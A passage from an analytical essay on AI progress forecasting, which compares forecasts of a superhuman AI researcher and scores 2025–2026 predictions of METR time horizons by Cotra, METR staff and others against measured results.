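The largest single influence was METR's assessment of Anthropic. METR found that progress was about twice as fast as before and attributed roughly 80% of the current acceleration to AI, which Lifland and colleagues converted to a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. If the same 80% share applies on a logarithmic scale across METR's full range of 1.3 to 3 times the old pace, AI's contribution could be between 1.2-fold and 2.4-fold.

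They then forecast the superhuman AI researcher in several ways:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Extend recent progress in research taste (judging which research is worth doing) | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research work at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up gained per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
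| Davidson's simplified calculation, if software progress feeds on itself | 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

None of these methods extends METR's time horizons directly, although the last may use them as one of the AI Futures Model's three anchors. Even a perfect measurement of the current horizon would therefore change this forecast very little, but a substantial correction to METR's estimate for Anthropic, which outsiders can't check, could change it a lot.

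The earliest date in the table is particularly sensitive to such a correction. Before the update, even the project's most aggressive set of inputs gave less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November 2026. Keeping only the simulation runs that match that speed-up therefore discards more than 96% of all runs and leaves those with unusually fast automation. If the true speed-up is 1.2-fold, the method has kept the wrong runs. When the group also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, the forecast became slower because the remaining runs had less extreme growth.

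The group published quickly because it thought the matter was urgent, and warned that there might be errors. It had not yet established why its earlier simulation had been so far off. The results are a good reason to take 2027 seriously, but their agreement on dates between early 2027 and mid-2028 is weaker evidence than it seems, because several of them use the same company's data.

Other researchers still expect a much longer wait. In a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, the researcher Ege Erdil gave 2040 as the median date for full automation. That date is later partly because full automation would include work far removed from AI research. Errors in today's horizon can't explain the rest of the difference, because even if horizons went back to doubling every seven months, they would reach roughly 100,000 working years by 2040. A median that late only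 makes sense if growth slows sharply, or if AI with long horizons on METR's tasks still can't do a large share of the work in the economy.

### Scoring forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Forecasts for the next year or so are easier to check. In 2025 ryan_greenblatt had seen reasonably strong arguments for very fast progress, which could have meant a 50% horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, 1.8 doublings short. The first model that METR measured above eight hours was Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, about six months late. ryan_greenblatt took the faster scenario seriously, but it wasn't a median forecast, so it doesn't count as a failed prediction.

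In an informal poll in late 2025, before METR had published a result for Claude Opus 4.5, METR staff forecast the longest horizon that METR would measure by the end of 2026. They gave an average probability of 68% that it would pass 16 hours (twelve responses) and 29% that it would pass 32 hours (ten responses). The longest horizon at the time was just under three hours, so passing 16 hours would take about two and a half doublings.

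On January 14, 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, Cotra forecast a median of 24 hours for the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but Cotra set the median higher because recent growth might be faster.

Seven weeks later, Cotra thought this was much too low. Of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, Opus 4.6 had solved 14 at least some of the time, four of them reliably. Agents had also completed a few very precisely specified projects that would take people weeks or months. Cotra now guessed that horizons on tasks like METR's would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, but doubted that METR could produce enough long tasks to measure horizons of that length.

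By November, Kinniment and colleagues had measured horizons of up to 27 hours on the new TH2 tasks. In an article on the same update, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) cited The Information as reporting that models including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a work week. That usually means 40 hours, but it could also be a loose description of 27 hours, which is more than three working days.

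The forecasters had the older tasks in mind, or at least similar ones. If horizons on those tasks had kept doubling every 3.6 months after Opus 4.6, they would have reached about 68 hours in November. The results therefore depend on which figure counts as the outcome:

| Forecast for the end of 2026 | 27 hours | 40 hours | 68 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, January: 15 to 40 hours, median 24 | Close to the median | At the upper end | Above the range |
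| METR staff: 68% for more than 16 hours | Happened | Happened | Happened |
| METR staff: 29% for more than 32 hours | Did not happen | Happened | Happened |
| Cotra, March: more than 100 hours | 1.9 doublings short | 1.3 doublings short | 0.6 doublings short |

Measured against a time horizon of 27 hours, Cotra's January median was 0.17 of a doubling too low, and the January forecast, which looked pessimistic, was much more accurate than the March forecast that replaced it. Measured against a horizon of 68 hours, the March forecast was closer.

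The staff's two probabilities can be scored by squaring the difference between each probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. If the outcome is 27 hours, the staff's average score is 0.09, which is good. If it is 40 or 68 hours, the score is 0.30, worse than always answering 50%. The forecasts are the same in each case, and the scores differ only because the time horizon was measured differently.

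One more strong model measured in December could still decide the second question and change the score, because a horizon that doubles every 3.6 months goes from 27 hours to 32 in less than a month. On the old tasks, the early version of Claude Mythos Preview had already passed the first threshold in May, but its measurement was in the range that METR calls unreliable.

METR's staff had anticipated this problem. They gave only about a 60% chance that their questions would have a clear answer, because the suite had too few tasks longer than eight hours.

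### Checking more than the horizon

Forecasts can be wrong about the effects of a given horizon even when they predict the horizon itself correctly. *METR Time Horizons*, from early 2026, estimated that horizons of around six months would let AI companies speed up their internal research about twofold, and that models would reach that level in early 2028 if growth stayed fast. In October 2026, METR found Anthropic's progress running at about twice its earlier pace, when the longest horizon measured on public models was 27 hours. Six working months is about 1,000 hours, so the twofold speed-up seems to have come about five doublings earlier than forecast.

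The comparison is rough because Anthropic's internal models may have longer horizons than public ones, the speed-up may be as small as 1.3-fold, and AI caused only part of it. But five doublings is far more than the disagreement over whether the current horizon is 27, 40 or 68 hours. When forecasts infer research speed from horizons, that inference may deserve more doubt than the horizon itself.

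*AI 2027* offers a broader test because it contains many dated predictions. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress on its quantitative measures was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of its qualitative predictions were on schedule. The estimate of pace depended on the averaging method. Averaging over categories of prediction gave 58 to 66%, and averaging over individual predictions gave 75%, with a median of 84%. By July, with more data, Lifland and Kokotajlo's preliminary estimate had risen to about 75%.

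Whether progress appears ahead of the scenario's schedule, somewhat behind it or far behind it depends on the indicator. Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's assessment of Anthropic that AI's speedup of research was five months ahead of schedule. Naam found that the scenario's 80% horizons were 111 times as long as those implied by in-house work at OpenAI and 114 times as long as those at Google.

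### From one year to several

The 2026 forecasts give little reason to think the forecasters were badly overconfident about the next year, at least on the 27-hour figure, but the sample is tiny. A range from the 20th to the 80th percentile, like Cotra's, should contain the outcome 60% of the time. If overconfident forecasters' ranges contained it 40% of the time, a single hit would raise the odds of good calibration over overconfidence by a factor of only 1.5. The staff's two questions add less evidence than two independent tests would, because both depend on the same horizon.

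The forecasts have erred in both directions. ryan_greenblatt considered very fast progress possible for 2025, but it arrived late, and Cotra's upward revision in March now looks too high against the measured figure. The AI Futures Project was surprised by how much AI had sped up research, and the trend that Malo and colleagues fitted to 2023 and 2024 underestimated every later model they checked. No simple correction, such as adding a year to every date, would have improved all of these forecasts.

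More short-range successes would not settle the long-range disputes, because different growth curves can nearly agree for a year and then diverge. The two main curves in the *AI 2027* method both start with a doubling time of 4.5 months. After a year, the superexponential curve's horizon is about 21% longer than the other's, and individual models typically differ from the trend line by more than that. But the two curves reach a horizon of ten working years at dates three years apart.
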